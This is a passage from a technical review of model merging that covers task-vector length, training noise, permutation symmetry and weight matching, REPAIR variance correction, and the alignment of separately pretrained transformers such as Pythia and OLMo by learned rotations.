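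Their results also don't fully support their practical advice. They write that TIES, alone or with DARE, gives the best merged models at every size if the experts train for two to five times the optimal duration. But task arithmetic's best scores, averaged over four areas, were 43.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 62.3% for the 4-billion one, compared with 39.5% and 59.8% for TIES. (These averages use the best duration for each area separately, so no single merged model achieved them.) Longer training also didn't always help TIES. The 2-billion-parameter TIES merge refused 36% of harmful requests when its experts trained for the optimal duration, but only 16.5% when they trained for three times as long.

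### Noise in training

Duration is only one setting that affects where an expert ends up. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, studied several others through what they call the *effective noise scale*. At each step, training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so every step includes some random error. For a fixed dataset and network, the amount of noise is roughly proportional to

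S = η / (B(1 − μ))

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and μ is the momentum, which sets how much of the previous steps' movement carries over into the next. With η = 0.1, B = 128 and μ = 0.9, S is about 0.008. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles it.

To see how noise affects merging, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint they trained two copies with a decaying learning rate, averaged their weights, and measured how much more accurate the averaged model was than a single copy. A higher learning rate reduced this gain with batches of 16 but increased it with batches of 128 or 256. When plotted against S, the gains fell on roughly one curve, which rose to a peak and then declined.

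The curve rises at first because copies trained with little noise are too similar for averaging to help much, not because they are incompatible. For instance, models trained with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.2 both reached about 75% accuracy, but averaging added 0.2 points at the lower rate and 1.2 points at the higher one. Copies trained at higher learning rates also had less similar internal activations. With too much noise, training became unstable and merging failed.

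Whether noisier training led to flatter regions of the loss depended on how flatness was measured. In a two-dimensional plot of the loss, a higher learning rate gave a broader basin. But by another common measure, the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, models trained with higher learning rates were in sharper regions. One therefore can't infer how well models will merge from a single measure of flatness.

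In fine-tuning, a moderate learning rate also gave the best merge. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 to classify satellite images, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Averaging two copies helped most at the highest rate, but the individual models trained at that rate were so poor that the best averaged model came from a rate of 0.00003. They then merged an expert on these images with an expert on another set of aerial images. Training both experts at 0.00003 again gave the best results, with normalised accuracy of 85.9% for task arithmetic and 88.0% for TIES. Experts trained at 0.0001 merged worst with the others, and experts with similar learning rates generally merged better than mismatched ones.

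Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate harms merged models more than it harms individual experts. The newer results are consistent with this at very high rates but suggest that the lowest rate isn't the best either.

### Duration, length or direction?

These experiments each changed something different, and most of them didn't measure how far the weights moved.

| Study | What changed | What else it measured |
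|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Length, along random and fine-tuning directions | Scores and loss, without merging |
| Horoi and colleagues | Duration | Size, overlap and signs of task vector entries |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | Duration relative to the validation optimum | Loss barriers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay | Similarity of activations, shape of the loss |

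A higher learning rate probably moves the weights further, but Zhang and colleagues trained models with very low rates for longer, up to 100 passes through the data instead of 20. We can therefore learn little about the effect of distance from their results.

In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of task vector length. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of eight tasks at two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.0001, for the same number of steps. The higher rate made the task vectors five to seven times as long. They then merged eight experts, only one of which had been trained at the higher rate, and averaged the results after letting each expert take that role in turn.

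| | Experts | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the lower rate | 89.9% | 70.4% | 74.0% |
| One at the higher rate | 89.3% | 63.6% | 59.1% |
| Same, after shortening the long vector | – | 70.0% | 73.1% |

The experts were almost equally good in both cases, but one long task vector lowered the merged model's accuracy by 7 points under task arithmetic and 15 under TIES. A higher learning rate could also have changed the vector's direction, so the last row is more informative. Yoshida and colleagues scaled the long vector down, which by itself can ruin the expert. To repair it, they briefly trained the shrunken expert to reproduce the original expert's predictions on unlabelled images, with a penalty for moving its weights far. The repaired expert had a much shorter task vector and merged almost as well as one trained at the lower learning rate.

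They explain the damage geometrically. If two task vectors are perpendicular and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, their sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter. When the longer vector is six times as long as the shorter (δ = 1/6), these values are 0.99 and 0.16, so the sum points in nearly the same direction as the longer vector.

That can't be the full explanation, because the sum still contains all of the shorter vector. Under the tangent approximation, the shorter vector would change the model's output as much as it does alone. Its task suffers only if the longer vector also disturbs the outputs on that task, or if limiting the longer vector's effect requires a small λ, which shrinks the shorter vector too. Either way, the problem is the difference in length between experts rather than a fixed distance from the base model.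 This fits the poor results for mismatched learning rates, and may help explain why Rahamim and colleagues found update size a weak predictor among adapters of similar length.

Merging can also suffer for reasons that don't seem to involve distance. Yoshida and colleagues also trained experts with label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to be less certain of its answers. The experts were as accurate as before, but merging them by task arithmetic gave only 51.0%, a larger drop than a long task vector caused. Longer training usually makes a model more confident, so in this respect it might even help merging.

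There is less evidence about direction. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors approach their final direction early in fine-tuning, and that merging experts saved well before the end can already give high accuracy. Later training seems to lengthen task vectors more than it changes their direction. But tuning λ can compensate for a uniform increase in length, so the small later changes in direction may matter more than their size suggests.

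Choosing checkpoints by the direction of their task vectors alone doesn't work, though. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the cosine similarity between two experts' task vectors for every pair of checkpoints and considers stopping each expert where it best balances skill against interference. Any interference penalty large enough to change the choice led to a checkpoint where one expert had barely begun training. That expert's task vector interfered little only because it was tiny and undeveloped.

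Testing the merged model directly is more reliable and takes little compute, because merging requires no further training. But this testing requires checkpoints from before the end of fine-tuning, which people rarely share. Horoi and colleagues recommend releasing at least one such checkpoint, from about the point where validation accuracy levels off.

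## Why does averaging separately trained networks fail, and what does reordering their units repair?

Two networks trained separately from random weights share no base model, so stopping fine-tuning earlier or shortening a task vector can't make them easier to average. One obstacle is that their hidden units are in different orders. The unit that responds to fur might be the 12th in one network and the 300th in the other, so averaging weight by weight mixes units that do unrelated things.

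### Permutation symmetry

Two hidden units are enough to show the problem. Let relu(v) be v when v is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes

relu(x) + relu(−x)

which is |x|, the absolute value of x. Its first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and its second has −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Network B has the same two units in the other order, so its incoming weights are −1 and 1, and it also computes |x|. Averaging the two networks gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 whatever the input. If one swaps B's units first, its weights become identical to A's, and the average computes |x| again.

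At a fraction α of the way along the line from A to the original B, the output is |1 − 2α| · |x|. It falls linearly to zero at the midpoint and then rises back to |x|.

The same thing can happen in any layer. Suppose layer ℓ turns its input z into σ(W_ℓ z + b_ℓ), where W_ℓ holds the weights, b_ℓ is a constant added to each unit, and σ is a function such as relu that acts on each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by P reorders the units. Now replace

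- W_ℓ with P W_ℓ,
- b_ℓ with P b_ℓ,
- W_{ℓ+1} with W_{ℓ+1} Pᵀ.

Because σ treats every unit alike, reordering before or after it makes no difference, and PᵀP is the identity matrix. The next layer therefore receives

W_{ℓ+1} Pᵀ σ(P W_ℓ z + P b_ℓ) = W_{ℓ+1} PᵀP σ(W_ℓ z + b_ℓ) = W_{ℓ+1} σ(W_ℓ z + b_ℓ)

exactly as before.

A layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is about 3.6 million for ten units and more than 10^1,166 for 512. The counts for separate layers multiply, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for a ResNet-50 at about 10^55,109. Random starting weights make every ordering equally likely, so two training runs have practically no chance of ending up with the same one.

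### The conjecture of Entezari and colleagues

Unit order would be the whole explanation if two trained networks always contained matching units. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured something close to this. Their formal version is that, for a given kind of network, there is some width h such that every network at least that wide has a set S of solutions with two properties:

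- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, ends in S with high probability.
- Every network θ₁ in S has a reordering after which the loss barrier between it and any other network θ₂ in S is approximately zero.

The conjecture doesn't specify a value for h, so failure at one width can't refute it. A failed search for a good reordering can't refute it either, because a better search might have found one.

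The formal version is also stronger than it looks, since a single reordering of θ₁ has to work for every θ₂ in S. If training is equally likely to produce any ordering of the units, it is natural to assume that S contains every reordering of its members. Then θ₂, reordered in the same way as θ₁, is also in S, so the barrier between the two reordered networks must be about zero. Applying the same reordering to both networks never changes the barrier, so the barrier between the original networks must be about zero too. Taken literally, the conjecture implies that wide enough networks don't need reordering at all. Averaging very wide networks does sometimes work without reordering, but Entezari and colleagues did not set out to explain that.

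*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* separates two more useful readings of the conjecture. *Weak* connectivity means that each pair of networks can be connected by a reordering, which may differ from pair to pair. *Strong* connectivity means that a single reordering of each network connects every pair. The informal version of the conjecture is the strong claim, but most of the evidence supports only the weak one.

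For two networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights, Entezari and colleagues proved a bound on how much the averaged network's output differs from the average of the two outputs after a suitable reordering. The bound shrinks roughly like h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving it takes about 17 million times as many hidden units.

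Their experiments were mostly indirect. Trying every ordering is practical only up to about 16 units, which have about 20 trillion orderings. A random search (simulated annealing) lowered the barriers between shallow networks on easy image datasets but made little difference to deeper ones. They therefore compared pairs of separately trained networks with pairs made by shuffling the units of one trained network. A perfect search could always align the shuffled pairs. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers in the two groups changed with width and depth in nearly the same way. This fits the conjecture, but barriers can be equally high for different reasons, so it doesn't show that the separately trained pairs could also be aligned.

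### Weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to make the search fast enough for much larger networks. Reordering network B's units doesn't change the length of its weight vector, so minimising its distance from A is the same as maximising the total

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The difficulty is that each reordering appears in two terms, because it affects both the weights coming into a layer and those going out. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best set of reorderings is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They settle for improving one layer at a time:

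1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each layer, keep the other layers fixed and score every possible pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. The score is the dot product of the two units' incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly.
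4. Keep making passes over the layers until a full pass brings no further improvement.

In matrix form, the scores in step 2 are the entries of W_ℓᴬP_{ℓ−1}(W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀP_{ℓ+1}W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ.

In the |x| example, pairing A's first unit with B's first unit gives a score of 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0, while pairing it with B's second unit gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Similarly, A's second unit scores 0 with B's second unit and 2 with B's first. Swapping B's units therefore gives a total of 4, while keeping their order gives 0.

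The algorithm always stops because no step can lower the total and there are finitely many orderings. However, it may stop at reorderings that no change to a single layer can improve, even though changing several layers together would improve them.

Weight matching needs no data and takes between seconds and a few minutes. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing units that respond similarly to the same inputs (activation matching), which did about as well. A third method, which trained the reordering to lower the averaged network's loss, worked best but needed far more computation.

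On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between simple networks. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to produce the first zero-barrier connection between separately trained ResNets, but only after making the networks much wider. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) still treats such widths as a requirement of weight matching, and gives them as 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wide ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the ordinary one.

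Width probably helps because each unit has more candidates to match with in a wide network. If the units of both networks behave like random samples from the same distribution, larger samples will contain closer matches. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Ferbach and colleagues with using a similar argument to prove that sufficiently wide networks trained by SGD are linearly connected after alignment.

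Extra width doesn't necessarily lower the barrier steadily, though. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu found that the barrier after reordering in two-layer networks follows a "double descent" as width increases, falling, rising and then falling again.

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that solve the same task but have a loss barrier between them under every reordering, so low barriers must depend partly on which solutions SGD tends to find, as well as on width. They also merged two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100, one mostly on the first 50 classes and the other mostly on the last 50. The best merged model had a lower test loss than either network, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a single network trained on all the data.

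### Variance collapse and REPAIR

Standard deep networks still had high barriers between them even when their units were matched well. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced much of this to *variance collapse*, in which activations (the values units compute) vary less across inputs in the averaged network than in the original networks.

The cause is ordinary statistics. Let X₁ and X₂ be the values that two matched first-layer units compute before σ, and suppose that they have equal variance and correlation ρ. The averaged unit computes (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has variance

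(0.5 + 0.5ρ) · Var(X₁)

With perfectly matched units, ρ = 1 and averaging preserves all the variance. In the unswapped |x| example, ρ = −1 and the variance is zero. Jordan and colleagues found that matched units in real networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance.

Losing 30% of the variance in one layer would do little harm, but the losses compound. If every layer kept 70%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula doesn't strictly apply beyond the first layer, but measurements showed the same tendency. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the variance fell almost to zero by the last layers, which therefore computed nearly the same values for every image, making the images hard to distinguish.

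REPAIR corrects this by shifting and rescaling each unit so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the original networks:

mean(X_α) = (1 − α) · mean(X₁) + α · mean(X₂)

std(X_α) = (1 − α) · std(X₁) + α · std(X₂)

One measures these statistics in the two original networks, then runs about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network to compute the corrections. These can be folded into the existing weights, so the network keeps its architecture. The procedure requires no further training by gradient descent.

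The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the midpoint between two networks.

| Networks | Original networks | Average after matching | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | about 77 | below 1 | 56.5 |
| Double-width ResNet-50 on ImageNet | about 77 | below 1 | 64.2 |

REPAIR nearly closes the gap on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it improves the merged network from useless to mediocre, but a 20-point gap remains at the normal width.

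Variance collapse also explains why Ainsworth and colleagues could connect ResNets when earlier researchers couldn't. Ainsworth's group had replaced the standard batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which rescales activations for each input and so keeps the loss of variance from compounding. Jordan and colleagues compared the two in ResNet-20s of eight times the normal width. After matching alone, the averaged network reached 90.3% accuracy with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%.

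A network corrected by REPAIR no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals. A small barrier after the correction is useful to anyone who wants a working merged model, but it isn't linear mode connectivity, and Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly supports the original conjecture.

### Why experts from one base model keep their order

Crisostomi attributes the easy connections between fine-tuned models partly to pretraining having fixed the arrangement of their units.

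If the |x| network, with incoming weights 1 and −1, is the base model, fine-tuning might give one expert the weights 1.1 and −0.9 and another 0.9 and −1.2. A network with their average weights, 1.0 and −1.05, still computes almost exactly |x|. Weight matching would keep the units in their existing order, because each is much closer to its counterpart than to the other unit. Another order would match better only if fine-tuning changed the weights drastically.

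Copies that share only their random starting weights lack this protection because their units do not yet have stable roles at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues found that reordering the units may not help these copies.

Because unit order is stable, one reordering can also align whole families of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* tested this with VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. A reordering computed at the end of two training runs lowered the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8%, and it worked at every earlier stage of the same two runs. It also aligned other copies that had split off from either run after about five passes through the data. A reordering that aligns two base models should therefore also work for all their experts.

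### Experts from two base models

Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, pretrained two VGG-16 networks separately on ImageNet and fine-tuned them into experts on up to 12 image classification tasks, including flowers, satellite photographs and medical images. They used weight matching to reorder the second base model's units to align with the first, and applied the same reordering to its experts. They then used the average of the two aligned base models as the starting point for task vectors. Each merge took half of its experts from each base model.

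The table shows normalised accuracy (%) for plain averaging. TACT, short for task-specific activation correction, is their own method.

| Experts from | Correction | 4 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two base models, after reordering | None | 43.4 | 35.3 | 29.8 |
| Two base models, after reordering | REPAIR | 55.7 | 30.4 | 6.8 |
| Two base models, after reordering | TACT | 76.8 | 66.7 | 55.3 |
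| One base model | None | 70.9 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
| One base model | TACT | 88.9 | 81.9 | 73.4 |

Reordering alone left the merged models far behind those made from one base model. Retraining the final classification layer helped only a little, so a mismatch between that layer and the features it receives explained little of the damage. REPAIR helped with four tasks but failed with twelve. In a merge of four experts made by task arithmetic, Sharma and colleagues found that REPAIR had made the variance of the activations far too large instead of too small. The exact REPAIR figures may be unreliable, because the published results contain an impossible entry in which the worst task scores higher than the average of all tasks.

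REPAIR uses one set of corrections for a mixture of all the tasks. TACT instead computes a separate set for each task, to match the activations of that task's own expert. This works much better, but the user must know which task an input belongs to and load the right corrections. The corrections add only 0.4% more parameters to a ViT-B/16, but the result is no longer quite a single model that handles every task.

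TACT also improved merges of experts from one base model by 18 to 23 points, so much of its benefit doesn't depend on having two base models. With TACT applied to both, merges across two base models still scored 12 to 18 points lower than merges within one. This was a favourable test, because the two base models had the same architecture and were trained on the same data.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a shared base model can be too weak to help. They averaged 12 experts fine-tuned from a ViT-B/16. Normalised accuracy was 31.6% when the base model had been pretrained on 1.2 million images and 88.9% when it had been pretrained on 14 million. With the weaker base model, an error barrier separated the experts even from the base model. Having units in the same order is evidently not enough if fine-tuning has to change too much.

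### Three or more networks

Sharma and colleagues stopped at two base models because aligning more than two is harder. Matching B to A and C to A doesn't guarantee that B and C match each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* tested this by aligning two networks with a third and then measuring the barrier between the first two. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed well above the barrier left by aligning those two directly, so strong connectivity remains unproven for networks of ordinary width.

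The failure could come from the matching algorithm rather than the networks. In the same experiments, weight matching found no good reordering for networks from roughly the first 80 passes through the data, even though the reordering computed at the end of training also worked on those networks. Weight matching seems to rely on large weights, which take time to develop.

To combine several networks, Ainsworth and colleagues proposed aligning each one in turn with the mean of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean may be a bad network, since the others aren't aligned yet. It improves on the method by merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, though this takes more computing.

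Separately computed reorderings can contradict each other. Reordering a network to match a second, then a third, then the first again should return it to where it began, but Crisostomi found that with weight matching it ended up about 41 away in weight space. It still computed the same outputs, but the loss and accuracy curves between it and the original showed that the two were in different basins. Crisostomi's method, C²M³, maps every network to one shared ordering, so a round trip always returns a network to its original weights. It improved accuracy by up to 20% when merging five networks. But consistent reorderings can still leave high barriers if the networks have learned different features.

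Nearly all of these experiments used image classifiers made of simple or convolutional layers. Transformers, which most large language models use, have further symmetries that reordering units doesn't address.

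## Can separately pretrained transformers be aligned and merged?

A transformer represents each token of text, or each patch of an image, as a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer computes an update from this list and adds it back. Since all the layers add to the same list, its entries need to stay in the same order throughout the network. Any reordering of the residual stream must therefore be the same for every layer, whereas a simple network's units can be reordered separately in each layer.

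A transformer's weights can also be changed in several ways besides reordering without changing its outputs. Two training runs can differ in any of these ways, so searching only over reorderings may miss a good match.

### Changes that leave a transformer's function intact

Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part processes every token separately, and one can reorder its hidden units as in any simple network. The attention part moves information between tokens through several *heads*, which work in parallel. The layer adds the heads' outputs, so one can also reorder whole heads.

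There is more freedom inside each head. A head computes a query and a key for every token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Let X hold the tokens, one per row, and let W_Q and W_K be the weights that produce the queries and keys. The scores are

(XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

Take any invertible matrix M, and replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The scores become

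X W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ Xᵀ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

which is the same as before, because M and its inverse cancel.

Suppose the query and key each have a single weight, 2 and 3 in one network and −2 and −3 in the other. Both networks multiply their inputs by 6, but averaging their weights gives 0 for both the query and the key. Reordering units can't fix this, because there is only one. Multiplying the second network's query and key weights by −1 makes the networks identical.

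A head's value weights, which produce the information it passes on, form a similar pair with its output weights. If the value weights are multiplied by an invertible matrix on the right and the output weights by its inverse on the left, the two matrices cancel again. Ordinary layers lack this freedom, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains, because a function such as relu acts on each unit separately, so mixing units before it gives a different result from mixing them after it. Attention has no such function between the query and key weights, or between the value and output weights.

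Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, restricts the query-key changes. It rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position, so M cancels only if it commutes with those rotations.

The residual stream has a similar freedom, which comes from normalisation. Before each part of a layer reads the stream, many transformers divide it by its root-mean-square size, an operation called RMSNorm. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size, so for any rotation G,

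RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G

Rotating the whole stream therefore makes no difference, provided that every matrix that writes to it includes G and every matrix that reads from it includes the inverse, Gᵀ. Multiplying the whole stream by a positive constant also makes no difference, because normalisation divides it out. Older transformers use a different normalisation, LayerNorm, and many have learned scaling factors for individual entries, but folding these extra operations into neighbouring weights converts the models to exactly the same form.

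Some newer transformers also have *gated* feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of hidden values entry by entry. Only one set has passed through a non-linear function. Doubling an entry in the other set and halving the matching weights in the next matrix leaves the output unchanged.

### Reordering BERT

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tested how well reordering units alone could align separately pretrained transformers. They merged all ten pairs of five BERT models, each pretrained from different random weights and with the data in a different order. They used activation matching on about 100,000 sentences from books. For attention, they found the best order of units for every possible pair of heads across the two models, then used the resulting match scores to pair the heads one to one.

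Matching the feed-forward units and simply averaging the attention weights gave a loss barrier of 4.31 for predicting hidden words. Matching the attention heads as well lowered it to 3.71. Perplexity at the midpoint was then almost seven times lower than with plain averaging, but still about 40 times as high as at the endpoints. The matched units weren't very similar either, with an average correlation that never exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.4 in the image networks that Jordan and colleagues studied.

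The barrier was higher when Verma and Elbayad reordered only the residual stream (7.3 to 7.6, depending on which layers' activations they used for matching) than when they left the stream in its original order (4.95). They point out that the whole network has to share one order. That would explain why reordering the stream helps little, but not why it raises the barrier.

They also fine-tuned each copy on eight language tasks and merged pairs fine-tuned on the same task. For these pairs, reordering that included the residual stream lowered the barrier on six tasks but raised it on the other two. The largest proportional fall, from 2.74 to 1.93, was on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing.

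### Adding rotations

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) added the other changes. They trained small vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two small GPT-2 models on a collection of books. All the networks had six layers.

Their version of weight matching reorders the heads and feed-forward units and finds the rotation of the residual stream that brings the two models' weights closest together. It compares heads by their query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ and value-output product W_V W_O, which stay the same under any invertible changes that separate the two heads. Their second method, *learned matching*, starts from this alignment and improves it by training. Each step picks a point near the middle of the line between the two models, measures the interpolated model's loss on a batch of data, and adjusts the reorderings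 and the rotation to reduce that loss, while keeping the original weights fixed.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reorderings only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

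The numbers are loss barriers. The last two rows differ only in whether the method could rotate the residual stream or just reorder it. Allowing rotation removed the barrier between the vision models and cut the GPT-2 barrier by almost three quarters, to 0.41, which still raises perplexity by about half.

Training changed the alignment from weight matching only slightly, shifting the rotation a little and leaving the order of the heads and feed-forward units essentially the same. But when training started from this alignment, the vision models reached a zero barrier within one or two passes through the data, whereas a barrier remained after 15 passes without it.

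Theus and colleagues also aligned two vision transformers of different widths, with residual streams of 256 and 512 numbers. A rotation can place the smaller stream inside the larger one without changing what the network computes. The loss rose near the smaller model, but they found zero-barrier paths by shifting the interpolation towards the larger one.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and both models in each pair had trained on the same data. The results therefore did not show whether the method would work for large pretrained models.

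### Aligning models with billions of parameters

In June 2026, Li and Shen, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied a similar method to publicly available models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their method, *dual learned matching*, changes both models instead of holding one fixed:

1. Use weight matching to choose the order of the heads and feed-forward units, and keep that order from then on.
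2. Give each model its own adjustable rotation and scale for the residual stream, and its own adjustable invertible matrices inside every head.
3. Pick a random point on the line between the two changed models and measure the interpolated model's loss on a batch of data.
4. Adjust both sets of changes by gradient descent to lower that loss, then return to step 3.

Each endpoint still computes what it did at the start. Only the models between them improve.

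On the 160-million-parameter model below, Li and Shen's method left a barrier of 0.27 when it changed one model and 0.18 when it changed both. Yet changing both models doesn't make any new alignments possible. Each model on the line between A and B computes the same function whether we rotate A's stream by G_A and B's by G_B, or leave A alone and rotate B's by G_B G_Aᵀ, because the rotation common to both cancels. Li and Shen prove this for the other changes too, so the benefit must come from easier optimisation.

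They tested it on vision transformers (ViTs) trained to classify ImageNet photographs and on several families of language models, mainly Pythia. They evaluated the language models on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the loss barrier, measured above the mean of the endpoint losses.

| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
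| ViT-S | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching did almost nothing to lower the barrier here and sometimes raised it, although it had removed most of the barrier between the small transformers that Theus and colleagues studied. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the alignment on data.

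The changes inside the heads also helped. Without them, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.48 for ViT-B, a model between the two ViTs in the table, and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. The Pythia increase came entirely from removing the value-output changes. Removing only the query-key changes made no difference, possibly because Pythia uses rotary position encoding, which limits the possible query-key changes.

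Li and Shen describe the barrier for Pythia-160M as near zero. It is small compared with 6.28, but still corresponds to a perplexity about 20% higher than at the endpoints. With alignment, ViT-L's accuracy on ImageNet never fell below 69.4% along the line between the two models, whereas without alignment it fell to chance. The original models scored 85.8% and 83.0%, so the worst model on the line is nearly 14 points below the weaker one.

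Size alone doesn't predict the barrier. Among the Pythia models, it fell from 0.37 at 410 million parameters to 0.18 at 6.9 billion, but the 70-million-parameter model had the lowest barrier, at 0.06. OLMo-7B is about as large as Pythia-6.9B, but its barrier was more than eight times as high, and its perplexity rose from about 11 at the ends of the line to 52 in the middle.

### Were the Pythia models really trained separately?

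One possible reason for the difference is that the models in each Pythia pair had more in common to begin with. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of each model with the same architecture, one on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, so their training data overlapped heavily.

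They may also have started from the same random weights. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post about retraining one of the models, compares the weights of the two versions at 2.8 billion parameters. After 1,000 training steps, their cosine similarity was 0.99. Networks that start from unrelated random weights would not normally be this similar so early in training. By the end of training, after 143,000 steps, the similarity had fallen to 0.43.

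Li and Shen didn't use the 2.8-billion-parameter models, and the comparison involves an early release of them, so it doesn't prove that their pairs shared starting weights. A shared start wouldn't make the results trivial either, because without alignment the Pythia pairs had barriers between 3.7 and 9.9. This agrees with what Frankle and colleagues found for most copies that shared only their random starting weights. But with a shared start, the units might have kept some of their original arrangement, which would make them easier to align.

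The two OLMo models seem to have been more independent. *OLMo* (2024) describes a set of 7-billion-parameter variants, all trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, that differ in architecture, optimiser and training hardware. Li and Shen paired the main model with one called the Twin. In their training notes, *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, the developers report that the Twin's loss repeatedly jumped and recovered, unlike the other run's, and blame bad random starting weights. This implies the two runs began from different weights. The instability could also have raised the barrier.

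Architecture may also matter. OLMo-7B and HF-1.8B, which has the second-highest language-model barrier in the table, both have gated feed-forward layers, which Li and Shen's algorithm doesn't learn to rescale. The barrier for HF-1.8B may also be high because one model in the pair trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. One could separate these causes by training several copies of a single Pythia model on the same data, some from shared and some from different random weights, and then aligning them in pairs.

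For now, the vision transformers are probably the better evidence that alignment works for separately pretrained models. In each pair, one model was pretrained on a much larger image set before training on ImageNet, and the other was trained only on ImageNet. These pairs also had higher barriers than most of the Pythia pairs.

### How much of the low barrier comes from training on WikiText?

The method uses the training portion of WikiText to align the language models, then measures the barrier on the test portion. The endpoints can't benefit from this training, but the models between them can. The perplexities for Pythia-6.9B suggest that they do:

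| Position along the line | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 13.4 | 16.2 | 92.8 | 557.8 | 87.7 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| After alignment | 13.2 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 13.0 |

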